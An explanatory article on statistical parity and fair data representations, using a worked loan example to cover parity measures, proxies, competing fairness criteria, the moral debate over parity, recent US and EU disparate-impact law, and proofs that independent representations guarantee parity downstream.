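# Statistical Parity and Fair Data Representations

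## What is statistical parity, and what is a data representation?

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion for automated decisions. A lender, employer or university meets it when all groups, such as men and women, receive each possible decision at the same rate. One way to meet the criterion is to base decisions only on a fair data representation, which is a version of the data about people that has been transformed so that it carries no information about group membership.

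Interest in the subject grew with the use of statistical models trained on past decisions, because such models reproduce the flaws in those decisions. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe St George's, a medical school that automated the screening of its applicants using records of earlier manual screening. Human evaluators had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English made more often. The automated system linked race, birthplace and address to a lower chance of acceptance, and kept doing so after the applicants' English had improved.

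### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. If all of them received the money, 60% of group A would repay it (360 people) and 40% of group B (160 people). The lender approves 300 applicants from A and 120 from B. Four symbols describe the situation:

- X is the data that the lender holds on an applicant, such as income, occupation and postcode.
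- S is the sensitive attribute, the group membership on which decisions should not depend. Here it takes the values A and B.
- Y is the true label, 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The share of a group with Y = 1 is the group's base rate, so the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4.
- Ŷ is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

Statistical parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B),

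or, equivalently, when Ŷ is statistically independent of S. This lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and so violates it.

Statistical parity can also be stated as proportional representation, where each group's share of the approvals equals its share of the applicants. Group A makes up 60% of the applicants but receives 300 of the 420 approvals, or 71%, so parity does not hold. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that proportional representation is equivalent to statistical parity. The criterion is also called demographic parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking.

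The definition of statistical parity does not include the outcome Y, so a lender can check parity without knowing who would repay. This is useful because the lender never observes whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Leaving out Y also leads to the best-known objection to parity, that it does not account for real differences between applicants.

### Measuring the shortfall

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of receiving the favourable outcome, here |0.50 − 0.30| = 0.20. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, used this difference to score their classifiers and called it "discrimination". Other researchers divide the rates instead, which gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 in the example. Parity corresponds to a ratio of exactly one, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes. Both measures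 are still used, for example in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which defines them for auditing recruitment software.

A familiar threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the text, which says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. (The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 2026 agenda included rescinding parts of those guidelines, according to The National Law Review.) With group A at 50%, group B would have to reach 40%, which means 160 approvals instead of 120, while full parity would require 200.

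A lender can look much fairer by the difference in approval rates than by their ratio. If it approved 2% of A and 1% of B, the difference would be only 0.01, but the ratio would be 0.5, worse than the 0.6 in the example. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Refusal rates in the example are 50% and 70%, which gives a ratio of 0.71, while the difference is 0.20 either way.

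### Parity for more than two outcomes

Many systems produce something richer than a yes or a no: a score, an interest rate, a choice among several advertisements. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave a definition that covers any set of outcomes and allows for approximation. They consider a rule that assigns each person a probability distribution over the outcomes, so that the rule may involve chance. Averaging those distributions over the members of group A gives a distribution μ_A, and averaging over group B gives μ_B. The rule satisfies statistical parity up to bias ε if

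D_tv(μ_A, μ_B) = ½ Σ |μ_A(o) − μ_B(o)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. The quantity D_tv is the total variation distance. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so a single ε bounds the disparity for every outcome and every combination of outcomes.

Suppose the lender bases its decisions on a score that estimates the probability of repayment. The score takes three values, and the lender approves only the applicants who score 0.9. The figures in the table are assumptions, chosen to fit the totals above.

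| Score | Group A | Would repay | Group B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (approved) | 300 | 270 | 120 | 108 |
| 0.5 (declined) | 150 | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.1 (declined) | 150 | 15 | 220 | 22 |
| Total | 600 | 360 | 400 | 160 |

For the yes-or-no decision, the total variation distance equals the parity gap, 0.20. For the score, whose three values occur with frequencies 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in group A and 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55 in group B, the distance is larger, at ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30) = 0.30. This is the largest gap that any decision based only on the score can produce, and it occurs when a lender lowers the cut-off to 0.5, which approves 75% of A and 45% of B. A modest gap in one decision therefore does not guarantee a modest gap in other decisions based on the same score.

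### Two criteria that take repayment into account

*Fairness in machine learning* (de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nineteen fairness notions. Two of the alternatives to parity matter most for understanding what is lost by enforcing parity.

Equalized odds holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group. In lending, this means that the approval rate among people who would repay does not differ between groups, and neither does the approval rate among people who would default.

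On the assumed figures, the lender approves 270 of the 360 members of group A who would repay, a true positive rate of 0.75, and 108 of the 160 in group B, a rate of 0.675. Each group contains 240 people who would default. The lender approves 30 of them in A and 12 in B, so the false positive rates are 0.125 and 0.05. Both rates differ between the groups, so equalized odds fails. With these base rates and 300 approvals in A and 120 in B, it would fail no matter which applicants would repay, because equalizing both rates would require a true positive rate of 0.9 and an impossible false positive rate of −0.1.

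Calibration by group means that, in every group, the share of people with a given score whose actual outcome is positive equals that score. For example, 90% of people with a score of 0.9 repay, in both A and B.

The lender's score is calibrated by group. Among applicants who score 0.9, 90% would repay in both groups (270 of 300 in group A and 108 of 120 in group B), and the lower scores also match the repayment rates in each group. The score therefore satisfies calibration by group but violates equalized odds and statistical parity. These three criteria generally conflict when the groups have different base rates.

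### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Removing S from the lender's data does not solve the problem, because other features contain the same information. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, or blindness.

Suppose the town has a northern and a southern district, and that three quarters of group A live in the north and three quarters of group B in the south. The north then has 450 applicants from A and 100 from B, and the south has 150 from A and 300 from B. A second lender knows only its applicants' postcodes. It approves 60% of northern applicants and 20% of southern ones, choosing at random within each district. On average it approves 270 + 30 = 300 members of group A and 60 + 60 = 120 members of group B. These are the same totals as the first lender's, so the gap is again 0.20, even though the second lender has never seen S.

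*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a similar case, in which a bank's system finds that people from one postcode often defaulted, and the postcode happens to correlate with racial origin. Researchers call such duplicates "redundant encodings", a term Dwork and colleagues used in 2011. Postcode is the classic example, since lenders once refused to lend to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there, a practice called redlining. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), on proxies in regulated decisions such as lending, adds surnames and occupations as examples.

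Removing the obvious proxies as well does not solve the problem, because features can reveal a person's group in combination even if no single one does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) cites browsing history as a combination of features that can reveal a person's gender. If 101 features each indicate a person's true group only 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them identifies the group correctly about 84% of the time. A model with access to all the features can use that signal whenever doing so improves its predictions, even if nobody intended it to. Dwork and colleagues argued that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile "almost surely does not hide homosexuality". They cited an informal study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

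Deleting features one by one can also remove useful information. Occupation, for example, may encode sex, but it also helps predict repayment, so a lender who drops it loses information about both.

### Representations and encoders

The alternative is to transform the data as a whole. A representation, written Z, is a transformed version of a person's data that later models use in place of the original data, X. The encoder is the function that turns X into Z. It may be fixed, so that the same input always yields the same output, or randomised. A downstream model is any model later fitted or applied to Z, such as a classifier, a scoring rule or a clustering algorithm.

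Machine learning engineers routinely turn a text or an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, before predicting anything from it. A fair representation Z should also be independent of S, while keeping as much as possible of everything else in X. In Zemel and colleagues' version, the encoder compares a person with a fixed number of reference points, or prototypes, and assigns the person to one of them at random, with higher probability for closer prototypes. Statistical parity then requires that a random member of one group be as likely to be assigned to any given prototype as a random member of the other.

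A much cruder encoder works for the loan example. It ranks each group separately by the lender's score, breaks ties at random, and records only whether a person falls in the upper or lower half of their own group. The upper half of A is the 300 people who score 0.9. The upper half of B has 200 people: the 120 who score 0.9, the 60 who score 0.5, and 20 chosen at random from those who score 0.1. Since exactly half of each group has the value "upper", Z carries no information about S. Z is still useful for lending, because on average 410 of the 500 people in the upper halves would repay, compared with 110 of the 500 in the lower halves. A lender who approves everyone marked "upper" approves 50% of each group.

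This encoder needs to know S, although the lender who uses its output does not. Zemel and colleagues also assume access to the attribute during training, and they let the encoder measure distances differently for the two groups. Removing information about a group generally requires data on who belongs to it, which is the opposite of what fairness through unawareness recommends.

### Who prepares the data and who decides

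Classification can be split between two parties so that only one handles the sensitive attribute. Dwork and colleagues described a data owner, whom the public trusts with people's records, and a vendor, who wants to classify those people for its own purposes. In their example from online advertising, a tracking network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences", and the bank Capital One used each visitor's segment to choose which credit card to show. Under their proposal, the network would have to assign people to segments by a rule that satisfies a fairness constraint. The bank could state its preferences about the assignment but could not override the constraint, so nobody would need to trust the bank.

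The constraint in that paper was mainly to treat similar individuals similarly, which presupposed an agreed measure of similarity. Zemel and colleagues kept the two parties but had the impartial one, perhaps supervised by a regulator, learn an encoder from data. The encoder satisfies statistical parity and also works for people who were not in the training data. Several vendors can then build classifiers on the encoder's output, each pursuing its own objective. In lending, a credit bureau might encode applicants' files once and supply the result to many banks.

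Later work uses the terms data producer and data consumer for the same roles. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) places responsibility for fairness on the producer, on the grounds that a fair representation ensures fairness in every later task. The practical advantage is that a regulator would have one encoder to examine rather than the models of every bank that buys the data.

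The arrangement requires the vendor to use a neutral downstream model, one whose only input about a person is Z, with neither S nor any other data correlated with S. A bank that receives Z and then asks applicants for their postcode has recovered part of what the encoder removed. If Z is independent of S, every decision a neutral model makes from Z is also independent of S, whatever the vendor's motives and however it builds the model.

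## When is statistical parity a good standard of fairness?

In the loan example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, because those are the shares who would repay. To satisfy statistical parity, it would have to turn away people in A who would repay or lend to people in B who would default. Defenders of parity therefore have to explain why the difference in base rates should not count. The usual explanations are that the difference is not real or that it is unjust.

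### Labels that record past discrimination

Models learn from records made by people who may have treated groups differently. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) uses an example from Reuben Binns. Suppose lenders have let men pay late but held women to the due date. Women's credit histories will then look worse than men's, even if the two groups are equally good at repaying.

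Suppose that in a group of 100 men and a group of 100 women, 60 people pay on time, 20 pay a month late and 20 never pay. Lenders forgive the men's late payments but record the women's as defaults, so the records show 80 men and 60 women repaying. A model that predicts these records perfectly will approve 80 men and 60 women, although the two groups behaved identically. Enforcing statistical parity removes this gap by requiring the same approval rate for both groups.

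Criteria that use the label cannot detect the problem. The model satisfies equalized odds according to the records, because in both groups it approves everyone with a record of repaying and nobody else. But it actually approves all 80 of the men who eventually paid and only 60 of the 80 women who did. A regulator could calculate the parity gap of 0.20 from just the decisions and the applicants' sex, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the labels, though a gap alone does not show that the labels are wrong.

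Hertweck and colleagues explain the reasoning with a framework that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian proposed in 2016. It separates the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as the ability to repay, from the measurements it has, such as a credit history. One worldview, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the underlying qualities, so any measured difference comes from biased measurement. Hertweck and colleagues interpret the framework to mean that parity is appropriate if and only if measurement is biased and the groups are equal in the underlying qualities.

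Both conditions matter. If 60% of men and 50% of women could repay, but the records showed 60% and 30%, the records would be biased against women, and statistical parity would still overcorrect for that bias.

### Differences that are themselves unjust

Binns gives a second reason why women's repayment records might be worse. Women are more often single parents, which makes it harder to repay loans. In this case the records are accurate, so the argument from bad labels does not apply.

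To deal with such cases, Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage to the framework. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they distinguish people's innate potential from the abilities they have developed by the time someone measures them. They use the term "life's bias" for the influence of schooling, family income and other circumstances on how far people realise their potential. Because of this influence, two groups could start with the same potential and end up with different abilities.

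The moral argument for correcting both kinds of bias is that it seems unfair to disadvantage people for things they are not responsible for. A woman is not responsible for a lender's bad record-keeping or for social arrangements that leave more women raising children alone. If the bad record-keeping justifies parity, the social arrangements seem to justify it as well.

However, not every difference in upbringing is unjust. Some parents read to their children more than others do, and on some views the resulting advantage is not unjust, even if the habit is more common in one culture than in another. Luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities for which people are not responsible, would disagree. Rawls's theory permits some inequalities that reflect natural talent, as long as class of birth does not influence them and they benefit the worst-off. So the case for parity depends on a theory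 of justice as well as on facts about the groups. Hertweck and colleagues arrive at the rule that parity is called for if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement is biased or life's bias is unjust, but they then argue that even this rule is wrong.

### Partial trust in the labels

Few people believe that a measured difference between groups is entirely real or entirely an artefact. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz describe the positions in between with an α-hybrid worldview, in which a fraction α of the disparity in the observed labels reflects a disparity in the underlying quality. A model passes the matching test if its decisions differ between groups by at most α times the disparity in the labels. If this worldview is right, such a model does not amplify the real disparity.

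In the loan example, the base rates differ by 0.20. Someone who sets α at 0 must insist on parity, someone who sets it at 0.5 can accept a gap of up to 0.10, and someone who trusts the labels completely can accept 0.20, the lender's actual gap. The test quantifies this disagreement but can't resolve it, because nobody observes the underlying quality and α therefore can't be determined from the lender's data. Evidence about α has to come from elsewhere, such as a study of how lenders handled late payments.

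### The objection from the perfect predictor

Hardt, Price and Srebro objected in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that parity can forbid even a perfect predictor. If the groups' base rates differ, a rule that sets Ŷ = Y for every applicant has a parity gap equal to that difference. Forbidding a predictor that makes no mistakes seems like a flaw in a fairness criterion. They proposed equalized odds instead, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

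The objection depends on the labels being sound. In the example of the forgiven late payments, the "perfect" predictor only reproduces the lenders' favouritism, and a criterion that permits it is too lenient. This reply works well when the labels record someone's judgement of a person, as past hiring decisions and performance ratings do. It is weaker when nobody disputes the outcomes. If the labels are accurate, the defender of parity has to argue instead that the difference is unjust.

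Hertweck and colleagues argue that even when injustice causes a difference between groups, it does not always justify enforcing statistical parity. They imagine a severe congenital disorder that pollution makes more likely. One group, the greens, lives near chemical factories because of discrimination, so more of its children have the disorder. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. If the disorder affects 30 of every 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 of every 1,000 in the other group, the oranges, then using the test means treating 3% of greens and 1% of oranges. To reach parity, doctors would have to withhold the cure from green children who need it or treat orange children who do not, causing them migraines.

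The difference here is unjust, but parity is the wrong response. The accurate test gives each individual the treatment that is best for them, so nobody has a complaint against it, and any departure from it would harm someone without helping anyone. The argument therefore doesn't depend on adding up benefits across people.

This argument applies less clearly to jobs and loans. Almost everyone who applies for a job wants it, including a person who would do it slightly worse because of an unjustly poor education. That person has a complaint against accurate selection. Hertweck and colleagues respond that such goods do not always benefit the recipient either, since a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding. That is true of some applicants, but hiring still differs from the medical case, which was clear because nobody would be better off with a different decision.

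The paper's other counterexample supports parity where there has been no injustice. After a flood, an algorithm sends rescue drones where they will save the most lives. Orange people mostly live in the crowded city and green people in the suburbs, by harmless preference, so an orange person is ten times as likely to be rescued as a green person. The paper argues that everyone equally deserves rescue, so a person's chance of rescue should not depend on their group, although a sound policy would compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

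Hertweck and colleagues concede that this example is less robust than the medical one. It also supports a slightly different standard from parity. If everyone equally deserves rescue, then suburban people should have the same chance of being rescued as city people, whatever their group. An algorithm could satisfy parity by rescuing the few greens who live in the city and continuing to ignore the suburbs.

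*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) takes a similar middle position. It holds that unequal base rates alone do not discredit parity, which deserves consideration when there is some additional justification for it. It also warns that forcing parity on a classifier that lacks the necessary information can treat individuals unfairly.

### Unfair decisions that satisfy parity

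Equal rates may not be sufficient even where they are desirable. Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of decisions that satisfy parity but are still unfair to individuals. The numbers below illustrate them. A fair representation would prevent some of these abuses, because a neutral downstream model cannot apply one rule to the protected group and another to everyone else.

The first is reduced utility. Suppose talented members of the protected group tend to study engineering, while talented members of the other group tend to study finance. Each group has 100 graduates, 50 in each field, and 50 of them are talented. In the protected group, 40 of the talented graduates studied engineering and 10 studied finance, and in the other group the figures are reversed. A firm looking for talent hires everyone with a finance degree. It takes 50 people from each group, so parity holds, but only 10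 of its hires from the protected group are talented, compared with 40 from the other. The firm would have found 80 talented people instead of 50 if it had hired the engineers from the protected group and the finance graduates from the other.

A fair representation does not necessarily prevent this, because independence from group membership does not determine which information the encoder keeps. Field of study is already independent of group, so an encoder could pass it on unchanged and the firm would make the same mistake. A better encoder would use group membership to record whether each person chose the field that talented members of their own group choose. Exactly half of each group did, so this feature is also independent of S, and a firm that hired on it would get all 80.

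In the self-fulfilling prophecy, a decision-maker picks unqualified members of the protected group to justify discriminating against it later. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 50 in each would repay. A hostile lender approves 20 from each group, choosing people who will default from the protected group and people who will repay from the other. Approval rates are equal at 20%, and the lender can use the defaults to argue that lending to the protected group wastes money. A milder version occurs in recruitment, where some firms whose interview rates are audited invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

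If the lender's model is neutral, a fair representation stops the lender from deliberately picking good risks from one group and bad risks from the other, because the lender sees only Z. The data owner could still do this, since the encoder has access to S and could mark the wrong people as promising.

A similar record can also build up without malice. The encoder described earlier marks 300 people in group A and 200 in group B as "upper". Of these, 270 in A would repay (90%), but only 140 in B (70%). A lender who approved them all would satisfy parity, but group B would default three times as often as group A.

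The last example is subset targeting, which is possible because parity for a group does not imply parity for the subsets within it. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom are interested in a product. An advertiser shows its advertisement to the 50 interested members of the protected group and the 50 uninterested members of the other group. Exposure is equal because half of each group sees the advertisement. But if 40% of interested people and 2% of uninterested people click, the advertiser receives 20 clicks from the protected group and one from the other, so someone who clicks is almost always a member of the protected group.

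With a fair representation, an advertiser that uses a neutral model cannot set this up deliberately, but subsets of each group remain unprotected. For example, if half of each sex is young, an encoder can give one mark to young women and older men and another to everyone else, and the mark will be independent of sex. Yet a lender who approves everyone with the first mark and no one else will approve every young woman and no older woman. To prevent this, the data owner would have to define S as the combination of sex and age. An advertiser that records clicks also gains new data that may correlate with S, and a model that uses those data is no longer neutral.

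### Treating similar people differently

Dwork and colleagues concluded that fairness requires treating similar individuals similarly, but they did not abandon parity. Their discussion of credit advertising shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to the protected group, and 90 of them have low credit scores while 10 have high scores. Of the other 900 people, 90 have low scores and 810 have high scores. A bank shows its better loan offer to people with high scores. It treats people with similar scores alike, but 90% of the majority sees the better offer and only 10% of the protected group does.

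This gap is worrying partly because a hostile bank could exploit it. The bank could replace its ordinary offer to low scorers with an insulting one, driving away 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else. Parity would prevent this. But if the bank must also give everyone in the same score band the same chance of the better offer, parity forces it to give low and high scorers the same chance too, which makes the score useless.

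Dwork and colleagues' solution, which they call fair affirmative action, keeps parity and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes the similar-treatment requirement between groups. Their procedure matches members of the protected group with counterparts in the majority, at the smallest total distance that achieves parity, and treats them as it treats those counterparts. The rationale is that current scores may not reflect potential that went undeveloped because of unequal access to resources. On that view, the strongest members of one group should be compared with the strongest members of the other, even if their scores differ.

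This approach uses group membership openly. Many methods try to avoid that by using the sensitive attribute only during training, not as an input to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley found in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018) that models trained this way can still treat people differently by group, through proxies.

Their first experiment used 2,000 artificial job applicants. Women had five years of work experience on average and men eleven. Past hiring had depended only on experience, so employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair on average. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the past decisions while keeping hiring rates nearly equal, and gave it experience and hair length but not sex. It achieved near-parity by favouring long hair. It therefore rejected some short-haired women whose experience would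 have got them hired under the old practice, and selected some less experienced men because they had long hair.

A second experiment used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained towards parity on these labels helped applicants who resembled women in other respects, such as country of origin and area of interest. Some of the applicants it helped were men, and women with profiles more typical of men lost out.

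Lipton and colleagues also proved that the most accurate way to reach a given degree of parity is to use group membership explicitly and set a separate cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, so no woman loses her place to a less experienced woman because her hair is shorter. They object to hiding the different treatment, but don't settle whether it is justified.

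In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. They trained image classifiers on photographs of faces, with varying pressure towards parity, and then tried to recover sex or race from the networks' internal state. The stronger the pressure, the more accurately they could recover it. They then built a network that explicitly predicted the protected attribute in one output and the task in another, and merged the two outputs to equalise the rates. Its decisions closely matched those of the networks trained towards parity. They concluded that the usual methods of training towards parity also amount to different treatment by race or sex, and are likely to be unlawful in many settings in the United States.

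These networks had to satisfy parity only in their final decisions, so they could still compute sex along the way. A fair representation must not contain that information, but the objection then applies to the encoder. In the loan example, the encoder fills the upper half of group B by going below a score of 0.9 to include all 60 members who score 0.5 and 20 who score 0.1, yet it marks all 150 members of group A who score 0.5 as "lower". Someone who thinks the score understates B's reliability would see this as a correction, while someone who trusts the score would see it as discrimination against A. Because the score is calibrated in this example, the first person would have to argue that the repayment records are biased or that the difference behind them is unjust.

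### What the law requires

US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. In employment, disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class, according to the summary in Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

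Disparate impact law does not require parity. An employer can defend a practice that produces unequal results by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding when a disparity deserves scrutiny, but vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint, according to research by Raghavan and colleagues that Hertweck and colleagues cite.

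The 1991 amendments also forbid employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. An encoder that ranked job applicants' test scores separately by sex would be hard to reconcile with that provision.

Federal policy has turned against disparate impact since April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, which cover recipients of federal funds. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*,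 2026), and so did the Department of Health and Human Services (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*).

The change most relevant to the loan example came on April 22, 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its equal credit opportunity rules and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21. Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms have sued, arguing that the statute does allow disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027.

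In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* says that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. This is close to a legal form of the treatment objection. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the disparate-impact doctrine on different grounds. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she writes that the test under this doctrine is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. That test does not require equal rates.

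The opinion binds only the EEOC. It does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC's agenda had projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to The National Law Review. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue employers over unequal results, while the federal government regards some efforts to equalise those results as discrimination.

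The European Union has kept the equivalent doctrine, which it calls indirect discrimination. Directive 2000/43/EC prohibits neutral practices that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive covers goods and services available to the public as well as employment, so it can apply to lending. It sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, and a lender can still justify unequal approval rates. EU law also limits how far an employer may go to equalise outcomes. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because that rule allowed exceptions in favour of individual men.

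## Why does an independent representation guarantee parity downstream?

If a representation Z has the same mix of values in both groups, and a lender treats everyone with the same value alike, then both groups have the same approval rate.

Suppose a credit bureau gives each applicant one of three marks, and in both groups 30% of people receive "high", 50% "middle" and 20% "low". Group A has 600 people, so 180 are marked high, 300 middle and 120 low. Group B has 400, so the counts are 120, 200 and 80. A bank that sees only the marks approves everyone marked high, tosses a fair coin for everyone marked middle, and refuses the rest. On average it approves 180 + 150 = 330 members of A and 120 + 100 = 220 members of B, which is 55% of each group.

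This result holds whatever policy the bank uses. If it approves the three marks with probabilities a, b and c, its approval rate is 0.3a + 0.5b + 0.2c in both groups. Even a bank that approved only people marked low would approve 20% of each group.

### The general proof

The theorem assumes that the representation Z is independent of S and that the decision has the form Ŷ = h(Z, U). Here h is a fixed rule, and U is a source of chance, such as a coin toss, that is independent of the pair (Z, S). Under these assumptions, Ŷ is independent of S.

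To prove it, take any set E of outcomes, such as "approved" or "an interest rate below 8%". Dividing group s according to the value of Z gives

P(Ŷ ∈ E | S = s) = Σ P(Ŷ ∈ E | Z = z, S = s) · P(Z = z | S = s),

where the sum runs over all values z. Among people with Z = z, the outcome depends only on U, which has the same distribution in both groups. The first factor is therefore P(Ŷ ∈ E | Z = z). Because Z is independent of S, the second factor is P(Z = z). Substituting both gives

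P(Ŷ ∈ E | S = s) = Σ P(Ŷ ∈ E | Z = z) · P(Z = z) = P(Ŷ ∈ E).

The right-hand side does not depend on the group s, so any given set of outcomes has the same probability in every group. For a continuous Z, an integral replaces the sum.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, describe a chain from X to Z to Ŷ. They use the data processing inequality, which implies that no processing of Z, random or not, can make two groups easier to tell apart than they already are in Z. So if Z contains nothing that distinguishes the groups, neither does Ŷ. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, point out that this is useful in practice because parity survives when someone replaces the classifier built on Z.

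Since E can be any set of outcomes, the theorem covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. Unlike the score in the earlier loan example, a score computed from an independent Z has a parity gap of zero at every cut-off.

The theorem also covers several decisions taken together. If two banks use the same Z, and any randomness in their decisions is unrelated to S, then the pair of decisions depends only on Z and that randomness. Both groups therefore have the same chance of approval by at least one bank. Parity at each bank separately would not ensure this. Suppose each bank approves half of each group, but they choose the same people in A and opposite halves in B. Then 50% of A can get a loan somewhere, compared with 100% of B. In an example from *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), combining classifiers widens an existing gap between two groups' chances of at least one acceptance, and the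 gap does not return to its original size until after 15 compositions.

Nothing in the theorem requires Z to be useful. An encoder that gave every applicant the same mark would satisfy it perfectly.

### The converse

*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) notes that statistical parity is a property of one decision algorithm, whereas a fair representation has to ensure parity for every algorithm that uses it. If every yes-or-no rule based on a representation Z satisfies parity, then Z must be independent of S.

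For any set C of values of Z, the rule that approves exactly the people whose value lies in C has an approval rate of P(Z ∈ C | S = s) in group s. By assumption, this rate is the same in both groups. Since C could be any set, Z has the same distribution in both groups, which means Z is independent of S. With three marks, checking the rules "approve only high" and "approve only middle" is enough, because the share marked low follows from the other two.

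So if Z depends on S at all, some rule can exploit the dependence. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) identifies the rule with the largest gap. This rule in effect guesses each person's group from Z, approving those who are at least as likely to belong to a chosen group as a random member of the population. In the original loan example, group A makes up 60% of all applicants, but 71% at each of the scores 0.9 and 0.5, and 41% at 0.1. With A as the chosen group, the rule approves applicants with the top two scores, which produces a gap of 0.30.

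Auditing one or two downstream models is weak evidence that a representation guarantees parity. McNamara and colleagues warn that a data user who cares only about accuracy might deliberately test a representation with a weak model, which may miss information about S that a stronger model would use.

A particular decision can still satisfy parity when Z is not independent of S. Suppose Z marks 40% of group A high, 20% middle and 40% low, and marks 40% of group B high, 50% middle and 10% low. A bank that approves only people marked high approves 40% of each group. If it later also approves people marked middle, it approves 60% of A and 90% of B. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about thresholds in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*. An independent representation is sufficient for parity in a decision, but not necessary. A bank that will make only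 one decision may therefore not need a fair representation.

### What makes a downstream model neutral?

The theorem applies only if the bank's model is neutral. Let W be everything the model uses besides Z, such as the answer to an extra question on the application form or a random number. The model is neutral if W is independent of S among people with the same value of Z. Since Z is independent of S, the pair (Z, W) is then independent of S too, and the proof works with the pair in place of Z.

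The most direct way to violate the condition is to add S itself. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund, 2024) constructs a representation that contains no information about S but, combined with S, determines the task exactly. The following version for the loan example assumes that the bureau knows who would repay.

| Mark | Group A | Would repay | Group B | Would repay |
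|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 240 | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| Middle | 120 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Low | 240 | 0 | 160 | 0 |

In both groups, 40% of people are marked high, 20% middle and 40% low, so the mark is independent of S. But everyone marked middle repays in A and defaults in B. A bank that aims only for accuracy and knows applicants' groups can approve everyone marked high plus the members of A marked middle. It then makes no mistakes and approves 60% of A and 40% of B, a gap equal to the full difference in base rates.

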